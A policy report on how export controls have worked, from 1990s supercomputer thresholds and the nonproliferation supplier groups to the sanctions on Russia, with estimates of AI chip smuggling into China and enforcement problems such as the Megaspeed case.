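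MTOPS was also a poor measure of what a computer could do. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly data moved between the processor, the memory and other machines. Experts convened by the Defense Department in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the MTOPS rating by a factor of two.

Because of this flaw, a cluster's rating could also overstate its usefulness. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand.

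American agencies disagreed about how much clusters undermined the controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the State Department thought clusters had made powerful computers impossible to control effectively, while a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine. GAO now stressed the difficulty of building and running clusters, and warned that a higher licensing threshold would let countries buy machines they had struggled to make. The two positions are compatible, because clusters made the controls easy to evade for some work, but a buyer who needed a reliable machine for demanding calculations still gained from a licence-free sale.

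### The United States loosened first

Japanese and European suppliers did not cause the controls to fail by taking over American sales. GAO's *Export Controls* (September 1998) found that Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls and that American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in Tier 3 countries. Tier 3 countries could not get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

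In 1993 the United States pressed Japan to loosen the rules by raising the shared threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan agreed only to 1,500. The Wisconsin Project's *Japan should refuse American pressure to decontrol supercomputers* quotes a State Department memo that proposed ending the arrangement if Japan did not accept an "acceptable" level. The Wisconsin Project campaigned for strict controls, but the official record also shows that the United States asked for looser rules than Japan would accept.

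By 2002 the United States had raised its threshold alone, to 190,000 MTOPS, while the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement stayed at 28,000. This gave American exporters an advantage over companies that still needed licences. State Department officials told GAO that acting alone could make it harder to reach agreement on other controls.

The 2002 increase also shows that officials could raise a threshold too early. They relied on the computer industry's prediction that ten companies would soon sell machines with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, performing at close to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted the companies that May and found only one making them. There was also little sign that companies were losing business because of the controls. In 2001 the Commerce Department received just 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, six of them for China.

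Checks on buyers had fallen behind as well. American officials were supposed to visit exported computers in China, but the Chinese government set the schedule, and more than 700 checks were still outstanding in January 2002. A visit after delivery was also a much weaker safeguard than having a guard read the logs every day.

By June 2006 the United States had replaced MTOPS with "weighted teraflops" as its measure of computer performance, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), but it still sorted countries into tiers.

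### Are AI chips easier to control?

Goodman and colleagues listed features that make computers hard to control, including small size, large production runs, and many makers and sales channels. By those criteria, AI chips fall somewhere between a 1980s supercomputer and a 1990s personal computer, while lithography machines are much closer to the supercomputer.

| | Supercomputers, 1980s | Personal computers, 1990s | AI chips today | Lithography machines today |
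|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Large | Small | Small, but large data centres house them | Very large |
| Production | Small runs | Millions | Millions a year | Hundreds a year |
| Makers | A few, in two countries | Many, worldwide | A few designers, mostly using TSMC's factories | ASML, Nikon and Canon for advanced machines |
| Sales channels | Mostly direct | Innumerable | Direct sales, server makers and resellers | Mostly direct |

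Thresholds have already become outdated again. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, scores about 5,300, above the main limit of 4,800 for AI chips. As consumer products improve, BIS will have to restrict more of them, widen its exemptions or raise the limit. The 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review has the same weakness, because Nvidia's newer B200 chip is already far above it.

Clustering is an even bigger problem for a chip threshold, because developers already train large AI models on thousands of linked chips. Without the density test, a buyer could match the combined score of 1,000 H200s with about 3,400 chips that each score 4,700. Matching their actual performance would probably take more chips, since cheaper chips usually have slower memory and connections, and the buyer would also need more electricity. But software for spreading AI work across many chips is far better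 than what the Los Alamos officials had in 2000, so the difficulty of running a cluster offers less protection now.

BIS now also counts the combined performance a data centre provides to Chinese companies, whereas the 1990s controls mostly treated each computer separately. A large data centre is easier to find and inspect than a single chip, so it is better suited to the kind of supervision that India accepted.

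The biggest difference is the supply of substitutes. A country that wanted a cluster in 2000 could buy processors almost anywhere. China can make its own AI chips, but its factories still depend on restricted foreign equipment. A chip threshold can therefore stay useful for longer if the equipment controls hold.

The effectiveness of controls also depends on how much computing the buyer needs. By 2002, computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's requirements, so the controls could block few military uses. Developers of the most advanced AI models, by contrast, keep using more computing power, and a company with inferior chips may stay behind even as its chips improve. Controls can therefore help a government preserve a lead in AI, but they do little to prevent a military use that needs a fixed amount of computing, because uncontrolled hardware will eventually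 provide it.

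## What do other supplier groups show?

Four standing groups of supplier governments still coordinate export controls: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons), the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Since 2022, a looser coalition has also restricted exports of chips and thousands of other products to Russia. Economists have measured the results in far more detail than anyone did for CoCom.

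### Four regimes with similar rules

In each regime, members agree on a common list by consensus. Each government then puts the list into its own law and decides on its own licences, and no regime can punish a member.

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1975 | 1985 | 1987 | 1996 |
| Prompted by | India's nuclear test | Iraq's use of chemical weapons | Spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons | The end of CoCom |
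| Members | 48, including Russia and China | 42 countries and the EU, without Russia or China | 35, including Russia but not China | 42, including Russia but not China |
| Related treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical and biological weapons conventions | None | None for dual-use goods |
| After one member refuses a sale | Others consult it before approving the same dual-use sale | Others consult it before approving the same sale | Others consult it before approving the same sale | Others may approve the same sale, but report some approvals afterwards |

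The last row describes the most useful thing members do for one another. Suppose Sweden refuses a licence for a vacuum furnace because it suspects the buyer of working on nuclear weapons. The buyer will probably try to order a similar furnace from an Italian company. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, Sweden reports its refusal to the other members (a denial notification), so Italian officials already know about it when the second order arrives. Under the no-undercut rule, they are then supposed to consult Sweden before approving an essentially identical sale. Italy can still approve the sale, but it has to explain its decision to Sweden first.

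Wassenaar's version is weaker. For the more sensitive dual-use items, a member that approves a sale another member has refused within the past three years must tell the others within 60 days, so they may not find out until after the item has been exported.

It is hard to say how far weapons programmes would have got without the regimes. Each regime covers most of the important suppliers, so there is no similar group without a regime to compare it with. The evidence comes mainly from individual cases, in which other things were changing too.

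### Nuclear exports and the exemption for India

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. The two sides in the Cold War could cooperate on this because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

The group's first guidelines covered reactors, fuel and other specifically nuclear items. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found a secret weapons programme that had relied partly on ordinary industrial equipment from Western companies. In 1992 the group added a list of dual-use goods. It also agreed that, except for the five recognized nuclear powers, countries could buy reactors and fuel from its members only if they put all their nuclear facilities under international inspection. India had a weapons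 programme and would not accept that condition.

In 2008 the United States asked the group to exempt India, which it wanted as a strategic partner. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that objected, and a first meeting in August ended without agreement. American officials then lobbied the objecting governments, and India repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. On 6 September the group granted the exemption by consensus. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspection.

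Supporters argued that the exemption brought more of India's reactors under inspection. Critics replied that imported uranium would free India's own supply for bombs. Any of the objecting governments could have blocked the decision, but none was prepared to oppose the United States alone. American diplomats had isolated holdouts in CoCom in much the same way, though usually to add a control rather than remove one.

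The exemption also made the rule harder to defend elsewhere. China has built reactors in Pakistan, which has no exemption, and says a deal made before China joined the group in 2004 covers them.

### Missiles and chemicals

The MTCR began in April 1987 as an agreement among the seven largest Western industrial countries. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members should almost always refuse to export them. The 500-kilogram threshold is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead.

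Condor II is the regime's best-known success. In the mid-1980s Argentina was developing the missile with Egypt, using money from Iraq. Its planned range was about 1,000 kilometres, and much of the technology came from companies in West Germany, Italy and France. After 1987 those governments tightened their controls and the supply began to shrink. In 1988 American agents arrested an Egyptian-born rocket engineer in California for trying to ship heat-resistant missile material to Egypt. Egypt withdrew, and Argentina cancelled the project in 1991 and joined the MTCR two years later.

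The programme had depended on a few European suppliers, so losing them must have hurt it. But Argentina was also short of money and under strong American pressure, and its new president wanted better relations with Washington, so the regime alone doesn't explain the outcome.

The Missile Technology Control Regime did much less to stop countries that had another supplier. Pakistan and Iran both tested missiles in 1998 based on a North Korean design, and North Korea had never agreed to the regime's rules. Members can also loosen the controls without consensus. In 2020 the United States decided to treat large but relatively slow drones as if they belonged in the less strict category, after failing to persuade the other members to change the rule.

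The Australia Group was formed after a 1984 United Nations investigation confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment from Western companies. Several governments tightened their rules, but their lists of controlled goods differed, so a buyer turned away in one country could try another. Australia proposed a common list, and 15 countries met in Brussels in June 1985 to discuss the idea.

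Sharing a control list didn't ensure that members made the same decisions about exports. Between 2002 and 2006, Germany allowed companies to sell Syria more than 100 tonnes of chemicals that have civilian uses but can also help make the nerve agent sarin. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. When the sales became public in 2013, the German government said it had checked the civilian purposes and had no sign of misuse. Germany had broken none of the group's rules, because each member judges buyers for itself.

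### Why Wassenaar cannot carry the chip controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement's lists already cover chips and chipmaking equipment, but it is not a natural place for the newer controls, partly because Russia is a member and can block any addition to the lists. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the 17 members of CoCom began negotiating a successor in November 1993, when governments were trying to give Russia easier access to high technology. They included Russia in the new group even though it had been a target of CoCom's controls.

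The founding document says that the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states. Members can agree that a machine is sensitive, but they can't use the arrangement to say that China should not have it. Each government decides that for itself when a company applies for an export licence, and governments judge differently. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* gives an example from the 1990s, when China launched Project 909 to develop its own chips. Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers quickly sold it sensitive equipment while American regulators were still discussing whether to approve applications from American companies.

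The arrangement also has the wrong members for controlling chips. It does not include Singapore, Israel or Taiwan, whose government has direct authority over TSMC.

Even without Russia, members might reject the purpose of the newer controls. In *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, an excerpt from his 2023 Senate testimony, Wolf points out that the existing regimes deal with items with a clear connection to weapons. The American rules of October 2022 reach several stages further back in the supply chain, to the machines that make chips for computers that could be used to design weapons. Most of these items are commercial products, so a government that accepts controls on missile parts may not accept controls on them.

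The arrangement still works for routine business. Its members updated the lists again at their December 2025 meeting in Vienna, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). But Russia has used its veto to block several additions, and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI reports that a growing number of states, as well as the EU, have responded by adopting controls outside the arrangement. As of 2026, Wassenaar therefore maintains a shared set of older controls, while like-minded governments agree on newer ones elsewhere.

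### The coalition against Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports to Russia on a scale no regime had attempted. The American government counts 39 coalition members, including the United States and all 27 EU countries. Researchers at the KSE Institute, a think tank at the Kyiv School of Economics, use a slightly different group of 38.

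Many of the members had no law that allowed such controls. Wolf says that most of the allies had to impose them under their sanctions powers, so economists usually call these export bans "sanctions" as well.

Most members also gave up few sales by joining. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that Russia had been buying a nearly negligible share of the coalition's exports of the most sensitive goods, although Estonia, Latvia and a few other neighbours depended on it more. China buys a large share of the same goods, so a government that found it easy to give up Russian customers may not be willing to give up Chinese ones.

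#### The shared priority list

The coalition couldn't police every banned product with equal care. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan therefore agreed on the Common High Priority list, which names 50 types of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. Many of them turned up in missiles and drones recovered in Ukraine. The list has six tiers:

- Tier 1 contains integrated circuits, the goods of highest concern, because Russia makes few of its own and there are not many manufacturers in the world.
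- Tier 2 contains electronics for wireless communication and satellite navigation, among other things.
- Tiers 3.A and 3.B contain other electronic parts and mechanical ones such as bearings.
- Tiers 4.A and 4.B contain equipment for making and testing electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools.

The list uses the six-digit customs codes that almost all countries share, so a bank clerk or customs officer can spot a listed item from the paperwork without knowing how fast a chip runs. But the codes are broad. The code for processors and controllers covers the chip in a washing machine as well as much more powerful ones, so no one can tell from the list alone whether a shipment is dangerous.

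Members agreed much less on the rest of their bans. *Trade Sanctions Against Russia*, by Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, compares the lists of nine countries and blocs, counting the EU as one, up to May 2024. Together, the banned goods made up 33% of Russia's imports by value in 2021. Almost no product was on all nine lists, and 57% of the banned products were on four or fewer.

They also calculated how closely each pair of lists matched, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no relationship. The EU and Britain scored 0.92, the EU and the United States 0.52, and the EU and Taiwan only 0.19. Some of these gaps were harmless, since the lists also include furniture and drinks. But where the lists differ on goods that Russian factories need, the buyer can go to a supplier whose government has not banned the sale, as buyers could before the Australia Group was formed.

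### How much did Russia still import?

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so researchers have had to reconstruct its imports from other sources. Their results appear to conflict, mainly because different researchers compare the imports with different things.

*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) offers the best estimate of the bans' causal effect on Russian imports. It uses Russian customs records up to December 2023 and difference-in-differences, which compares the change in banned imports with the change in similar imports that were not banned. In an invented example, banned imports fall from 100 to 40 while unbanned ones fall from 100 to 90. The war alone would presumably have reduced banned imports to 90 as well, so the ban accounts for the drop from 90 to 40, or about 56%.

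Their actual estimate is almost the same. Imports of a product from a country that had banned its sale fell by 55% relative to other imports, and the drop reached nearly 72% by the end of 2023. The two kinds of import had moved in parallel before the war, which supports the comparison.

Russia replaced part of the lost imports through countries that remained friendly, such as China and Turkey. Its imports of the banned products from these countries rose by nearly 150%. Russian customs forms record where goods were made as well as where they were shipped from, so the researchers could tell new suppliers from new routes. About two-thirds of the increase came from goods made in the countries that had banned their export. Products made in friendly countries contributed much less.

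Imports of banned products from all sources were still 27% lower than they would have been without the bans. New routes and suppliers had offset about half of the loss.

The bans hurt Russian factories. Companies that had imported the banned goods before the war lost 14% of their revenue compared with other companies, and science and technology companies lost about 20%. Companies that had worked on military contracts declined too.

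*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a study from the French institute CEPII, seems to find the opposite. It compared imports of each product in 2021 and 2023 to see whether countries outside the coalition had replaced what coalition countries stopped selling. They had fully replaced these sales for 73% of the products on the priority list, compared with 37% of all banned products.

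The two studies can both be right. Emlinger and Lefebvre count products, giving minor parts the same weight as major ones, and compare imports with what Russia bought before the war. Egorov and colleagues estimate what Russia would have bought during the war without the bans. A country that is expanding its arms factories needs more bearings and chips than before, so its imports can return to their old level and still fall short.

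#### The revised figures for chips

The KSE Institute has followed the priority goods most closely. For its first two trackers in 2026, it used other countries' reported exports to Russia and found that Russia's imports of these goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period. The controls looked especially successful for chips, because Russia seemed to have lasting trouble replacing those it used to buy through the Netherlands.

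The third tracker, KSE's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026), published in October, overturned much of that by adding records of individual import transactions. It estimates that Russia's imports of priority goods in 2023 may have matched or exceeded their pre-war level before falling in 2024. Tier 1, the chips, is the only group in which estimated imports have consistently stayed above their pre-war level.

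Most of the trade missing from official figures came through Hong Kong and mainland China. Hong Kong's recorded exports of priority goods to Russia have more than halved since the invasion, but its actual exports may have roughly doubled. KSE puts the gap between official and estimated trade at $5–6 billion for Hong Kong and $6–7 billion for mainland China, where chips make up almost all of the gap. For the coalition countries, the gap is less than $1 billion.

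These estimates deserve more weight than the earlier ones because they use better data and because the institute, which supports stricter controls, was correcting a conclusion that had favoured them. The decline in 2024 is less certain. According to the first tracker, the transaction records became less complete after 2023, so some of the decline may reflect missing records. The gaps are measured in dollars, so higher prices may explain part of the apparent extra supply.

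*Officials warn of transshipment risks as strategic tech reaches Russia* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Ukraine has found Japanese-made electronic parts in about 90% of the cruise missiles and drones that Russia used in attacks. Most were civilian parts that had passed through third countries. The figure shows that the supply continued, but it doesn't measure how many more missiles Russia could have built with unrestricted access.

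### What did Russia pay?

Higher prices can weaken a buyer even when the goods arrive, because each missile takes a larger share of the military budget. Several studies have looked for this effect, measuring price as a shipment's value divided by its quantity.

Emlinger and Lefebvre compared what Russia paid for a product from a given country with what other buyers paid the same country, before and after the invasion. Prices rose by 13% on average, but by 122% for priority goods. Only a small part of the average increase came from transport and insurance. They think that suppliers outside the coalition mostly raised their profit margins once their Western competitors had gone.

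Bank of Finland economists Korhonen and Simola (2025) similarly found in *From sanctions to price surges* that prices of banned goods rose, often drastically, even when the goods came from countries without sanctions. According to The Moscow Times (2025), controlled goods from China cost Russia 87% more in 2024 than in 2021, while the price of similar goods shipped to other countries rose by 9%. Fortune (2025) reports the same 87%, but says the 9% refers to other countries' exports of the banned goods.

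A rise in the value of trade doesn't necessarily mean that export controls have failed. Between 2021 and 2024, the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76%, but the quantity fell by 13%. Russia was paying about twice as much for each bearing (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.02).

The second KSE tracker, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), has the largest estimate. It found that by 2025 Russia was paying China about 300% more for priority goods than China's other customers paid, or four times the price. Yet across everything Russia bought, the premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war. Both figures can be right because Chinese goods are often cheap. If China sells a part to most customers for $3 and to Russia for $12, while the average world price is $10, Russia pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 20% more than the world price.

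Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim that the controls caused the whole premium. In 2021, Russia was already paying China more than other buyers did, perhaps because it ordered better products or smaller quantities. The results also depend on how analysts handle the many errors in trade data.

The price evidence is less encouraging for the coalition on chips than on bearings or machine tools. The Chinese premium for machine tools was close to 300% in 2025, but the premiums in the two top electronics tiers were the smallest of all. Higher prices are therefore unlikely to explain KSE's finding that Russia's chip imports stayed above their pre-war level.

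### How the goods got through

About three-quarters of Russia's recorded imports of priority goods now come from China, up from 25–30% before the war. KSE estimates that China's share is 50–70%, depending on the month, when unrecorded trade is included. Hong Kong matters most for chips, and many of the chips it re-exports are probably Western products.

Other supply routes to Russia opened and closed quickly. In an average month of 2023, India sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million of tier 3.A goods, such as electronic components and navigation equipment. By August 2024, monthly sales had reached $137 million. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned India's banks in July that they could face sanctions for handling payments for such trade, and by September sales had fallen back to $7 million.

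The warning carried weight because an executive order of December 2023 let the United States cut off foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry. Such penalties on outsiders who deal with the target are called secondary sanctions. A bank could lose its access to dollars, which was worth much more than the profit on a few payments. Funke and Wende (2025), in *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia*, used an economic model to compare possible measures and also concluded that targeted secondary sanctions were effective against imports of critical technology. But the Chinese premium did not jump after the order, though it should have if Chinese sellers had suddenly faced a much greater risk. The threat may work better on a country with other important interests in its relations with the United States than on China, Russia's main supplier.

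Some sellers changed the trademark instead of rerouting the goods. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues found that switching from Western to neutral trademarks within the same product offset 23–40% of the fall in imports under Western brands.

China's role has grown again this year. Its exports of all goods to Russia rose by more than 20% in the first half of 2026, to $61 billion, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*, call China the decisive outside supporter of Russia's war and want the European Union to use access to its market as leverage. In April the EU added 60 companies and other bodies to its list of those facing tighter export restrictions for supporting Russia's arms industry.

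Some of Russia's shortages have causes other than export controls. Parallel imports, which are branded goods imported without the brand owner's permission, fell by 45% in the first 11 months of 2025. The Moscow Times' *Russia's parallel imports of Western goods fall nearly 50% in 2025* (2026) attributes the fall to tighter Russian rules and trouble at the borders. Russian data centres are also short of memory, partly because of export controls and partly because memory is scarce everywhere. In October Russia was considering allowing parallel imports of Samsung and SK hynix products again, according to Chen (2026), in *Russia considers reinstating parallel imports of Samsung, SK Hynix products*.

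### What do the stronger cases have in common?

Governments cooperate when they face a shared threat. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear exports during the Cold War, and the invasion of Ukraine united dozens of countries within weeks. Wolf argues that allies will join a plurilateral arrangement when the mission and the common threat are clear. Both are less clear for chips, since the Dutch and US governments disagree about how dangerous the remaining sales to China are. But agreement among members did not keep chips out of Russia, because by then the important sellers were outside the coalition.

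The number of suppliers affects the result more directly. Condor II depended on a few European companies, and its builders had no other suppliers. Pakistan and Iran could turn to North Korea, and Russia could turn to China. In this respect AI chips are easier to control than the ordinary chips in Russian missiles, which factories produce by the billion and distributors sell everywhere. China is the target of the AI chip controls, and it has no outside supplier of advanced processors comparable to what China is for Russia. Ribakova (2025), an economist who testified before a congressional commission on China, suggested treating the controls on Russia as a pilot for a future confrontation with China. The pilot is most informative about rerouting, since most of the increase in Russia's imports of banned products from friendly countries came from goods made in the countries that had banned them.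 Middlemen can resell AI chips in the same way.

The nuclear and chemical groups can also cite treaties in which most governments, including those of most buyers, have promised not to build the weapons in question. A supplier that refuses to sell a nerve agent ingredient helps enforce a rule that the buyer's government has probably accepted. Many developing countries have still objected to the groups. No treaty bars China from having powerful AI chips, so a Dutch or Japanese official who refuses a licence can cite only national law and the group's interests.

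Sharing notice of refused export licenses would be the easiest of these features to copy, because it needs no treaty and governments can do it confidentially. It would be most useful for chipmaking equipment, where three governments license competing machines and each can undo another's refusal by approving a similar sale. It would add less for finished AI chips, because one government already makes most of the decisions. The United States and Japan went further than sharing refusals in 1991, when they began to review each other's supercomputer export applications before a sale.

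## Where do chip controls leak when several governments must enforce them?

A licensing officer approves a sale based on where the chips are supposed to go, but whether they stay there depends on what people do later, often in another country. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the US chip rules assume someone can check how a buyer uses the chips, detect diversion and stop restricted companies from renting the same computing power elsewhere. The rules did not provide the means to do any of this.

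### Three ways around the controls

The simplest leak is diversion, in which a smuggler buys chips in a country where the sale is allowed and ships them to China. Chinese sellers have told reporters that they use shell companies abroad and label shipments as tea or toys, according to the Center for a New American Security's study *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

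With remote access, the chips stay abroad and a Chinese company rents them over a network. In the third leak, a front company or an unlisted affiliate buys the chips to hide the real buyer. In 2024 TSMC alerted American officials to a possible violation of the chip controls, and CNAS wrote the next year that TSMC was under investigation for making chips for Huawei. The leaks often occur together, because a smuggler usually needs a front company to place the order.

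| | Who has the legal power to act | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | The United States, over the chips and anyone who resells them; the transit country, over goods and people on its territory | Chip and server makers, shippers, and customs offices at both ends |
| Remote access | The United States, through conditions on the hardware; the host country, through its rules for data centres | Data centre operators and cloud companies |
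| Front companies | The United States, through the Entity List and the headquarters test; the country of registration, through company and fraud law | Banks, company registries and sellers, though the real owner may be visible only in China |

The United States claims authority over restricted chips wherever they are, but its agents need Malaysia's consent to search a warehouse there. Malaysian officials can search it but may not know which chips Nvidia sold to its owner. Chinese customs officers see many of the servers containing these chips arrive and have no reason to stop them, since selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes.

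### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model simulated two smuggling routes many times under different assumptions. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, cloud companies set up as fronts place large orders and ship part of them to China.

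Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, published a newer estimate in April 2026. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer B200 counts as more than two. The estimate blends two calculations:

- The diversion calculation starts with chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some shipments may never have arrived, then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed. The median result is 530,000.
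- The resale calculation starts with the black market inside China. It multiplies the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, then adds purchases that bypass the dealers. The median result is 700,000.

The first result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Suppose investigators and journalists have found 130,000 H100-equivalents that reached China. If that is a quarter of all the smuggled chips, which is about what Epoch AI assumes, the total is 520,000. If it is 10%, the total is 1.3 million, and if it is 80%, only about 160,000. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble those for chip smuggling.

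The next table compares Epoch AI's figures with earlier ones, in H100-equivalents. The earlier figure for 2025 comes from Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, who built on CNAS's work.

| | Earlier estimate (90% range) | Epoch AI (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
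| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI's medians are about 50% higher than the earlier ones, mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved newer and faster chips. The ranges overlap heavily, so the estimates don't really conflict. But they all rely on some of the same news reports, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

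The cases of the cloud company Megaspeed and the American server maker Super Micro account for almost 90% of the alleged chips in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI treated the cases as separate, but an American indictment of December 2026 links them. If some of the same servers appear in both cases, the database counts them twice.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap equals roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Super Micro case. But countries' customs figures also differ for ordinary trade, so smuggling may not explain the whole gap.

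The highest recent figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, where Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about a million of them. That figure is within Epoch AI's range, but it was published in December 2026 and may include chips that arrived in 2026. None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

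### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company founded in 2023, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how the company installed servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal at the time if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral, which makes it harder to tell how independent Megaspeed was.

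Whether some of the chips went to China is disputed. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the American government's request and found about 86,000 chips, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Nvidia told American officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

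American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. They and local police checked the company in person in Singapore in June 2025 (CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026)). Singapore is separately investigating possible corporate fraud and whether Megaspeed misled its suppliers.

On 8 December 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. According to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), prosecutors allege that he financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. They also allege that he conspired with a Super Micro co-founder and a former sales manager at the company to divert servers worth more than $2.5 billion. The co-founder has pleaded not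 guilty. Shao and the former sales manager are fugitives.

Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025. One of the three, a former contractor, pleaded guilty in October, but his plea is not a finding about Megaspeed's conduct.

Megaspeed denies smuggling. In December 2025, it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers (China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026)). In November 2026, it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)). Even if the census locates every chip, it may not show where the chips were earlier.

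The case involves at least four jurisdictions. The United States can prosecute people for breaking its export rules but can't arrest Shao while he stays out of reach. Singapore can demand Megaspeed's company records, and Malaysia can enter the data centres on its territory. China could confirm whether the servers arrived but has no interest in helping.

### What Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan have changed

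Singapore has relied mainly on its existing fraud laws. In early 2025 its police arrested three men suspected of diverting AI servers, and prosecutors charged them with fraud in a case involving $390 million of transactions. Such a charge depends mainly on whether a buyer lied to a supplier about who would use the servers. Singapore can therefore punish smugglers without adopting the American policy on China. But a buyer who tells the supplier the truth may break American rules without committing fraud in Singapore.

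Malaysia has gone further. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, for anyone exporting or transshipping American AI chips. In November 2026 the government said that data centres in the country must comply with the US chip rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). It was also preparing an advisory for operators about companies on American blacklists (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). Malaysia has reasons to be cautious about enforcement, since its data centre industry has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021. But losing access to American chips could cost it far more than losing a few suspicious customers.

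Malaysia is also planning a law that would use electricity consumption to detect missing chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Suppose an operator says it has 1,000 servers that each draw up to 10 kilowatts. If the building never uses more than 3 megawatts, officials have a reason to visit. They would need a physical audit to tell whether the servers are in China or just idle, because a chip's power use varies with its workload.

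Taiwan's main change was to list Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, which gives it its own basis for stopping sales to either company. Manufacturers also have to check who designed each chip, because front companies can't be identified from the list. American rules push manufacturers to check by presuming that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips made for data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule leaves manufacturers fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is not on an approved list.

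### The November 2026 rule on data centres

Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H200s. The rule also applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.

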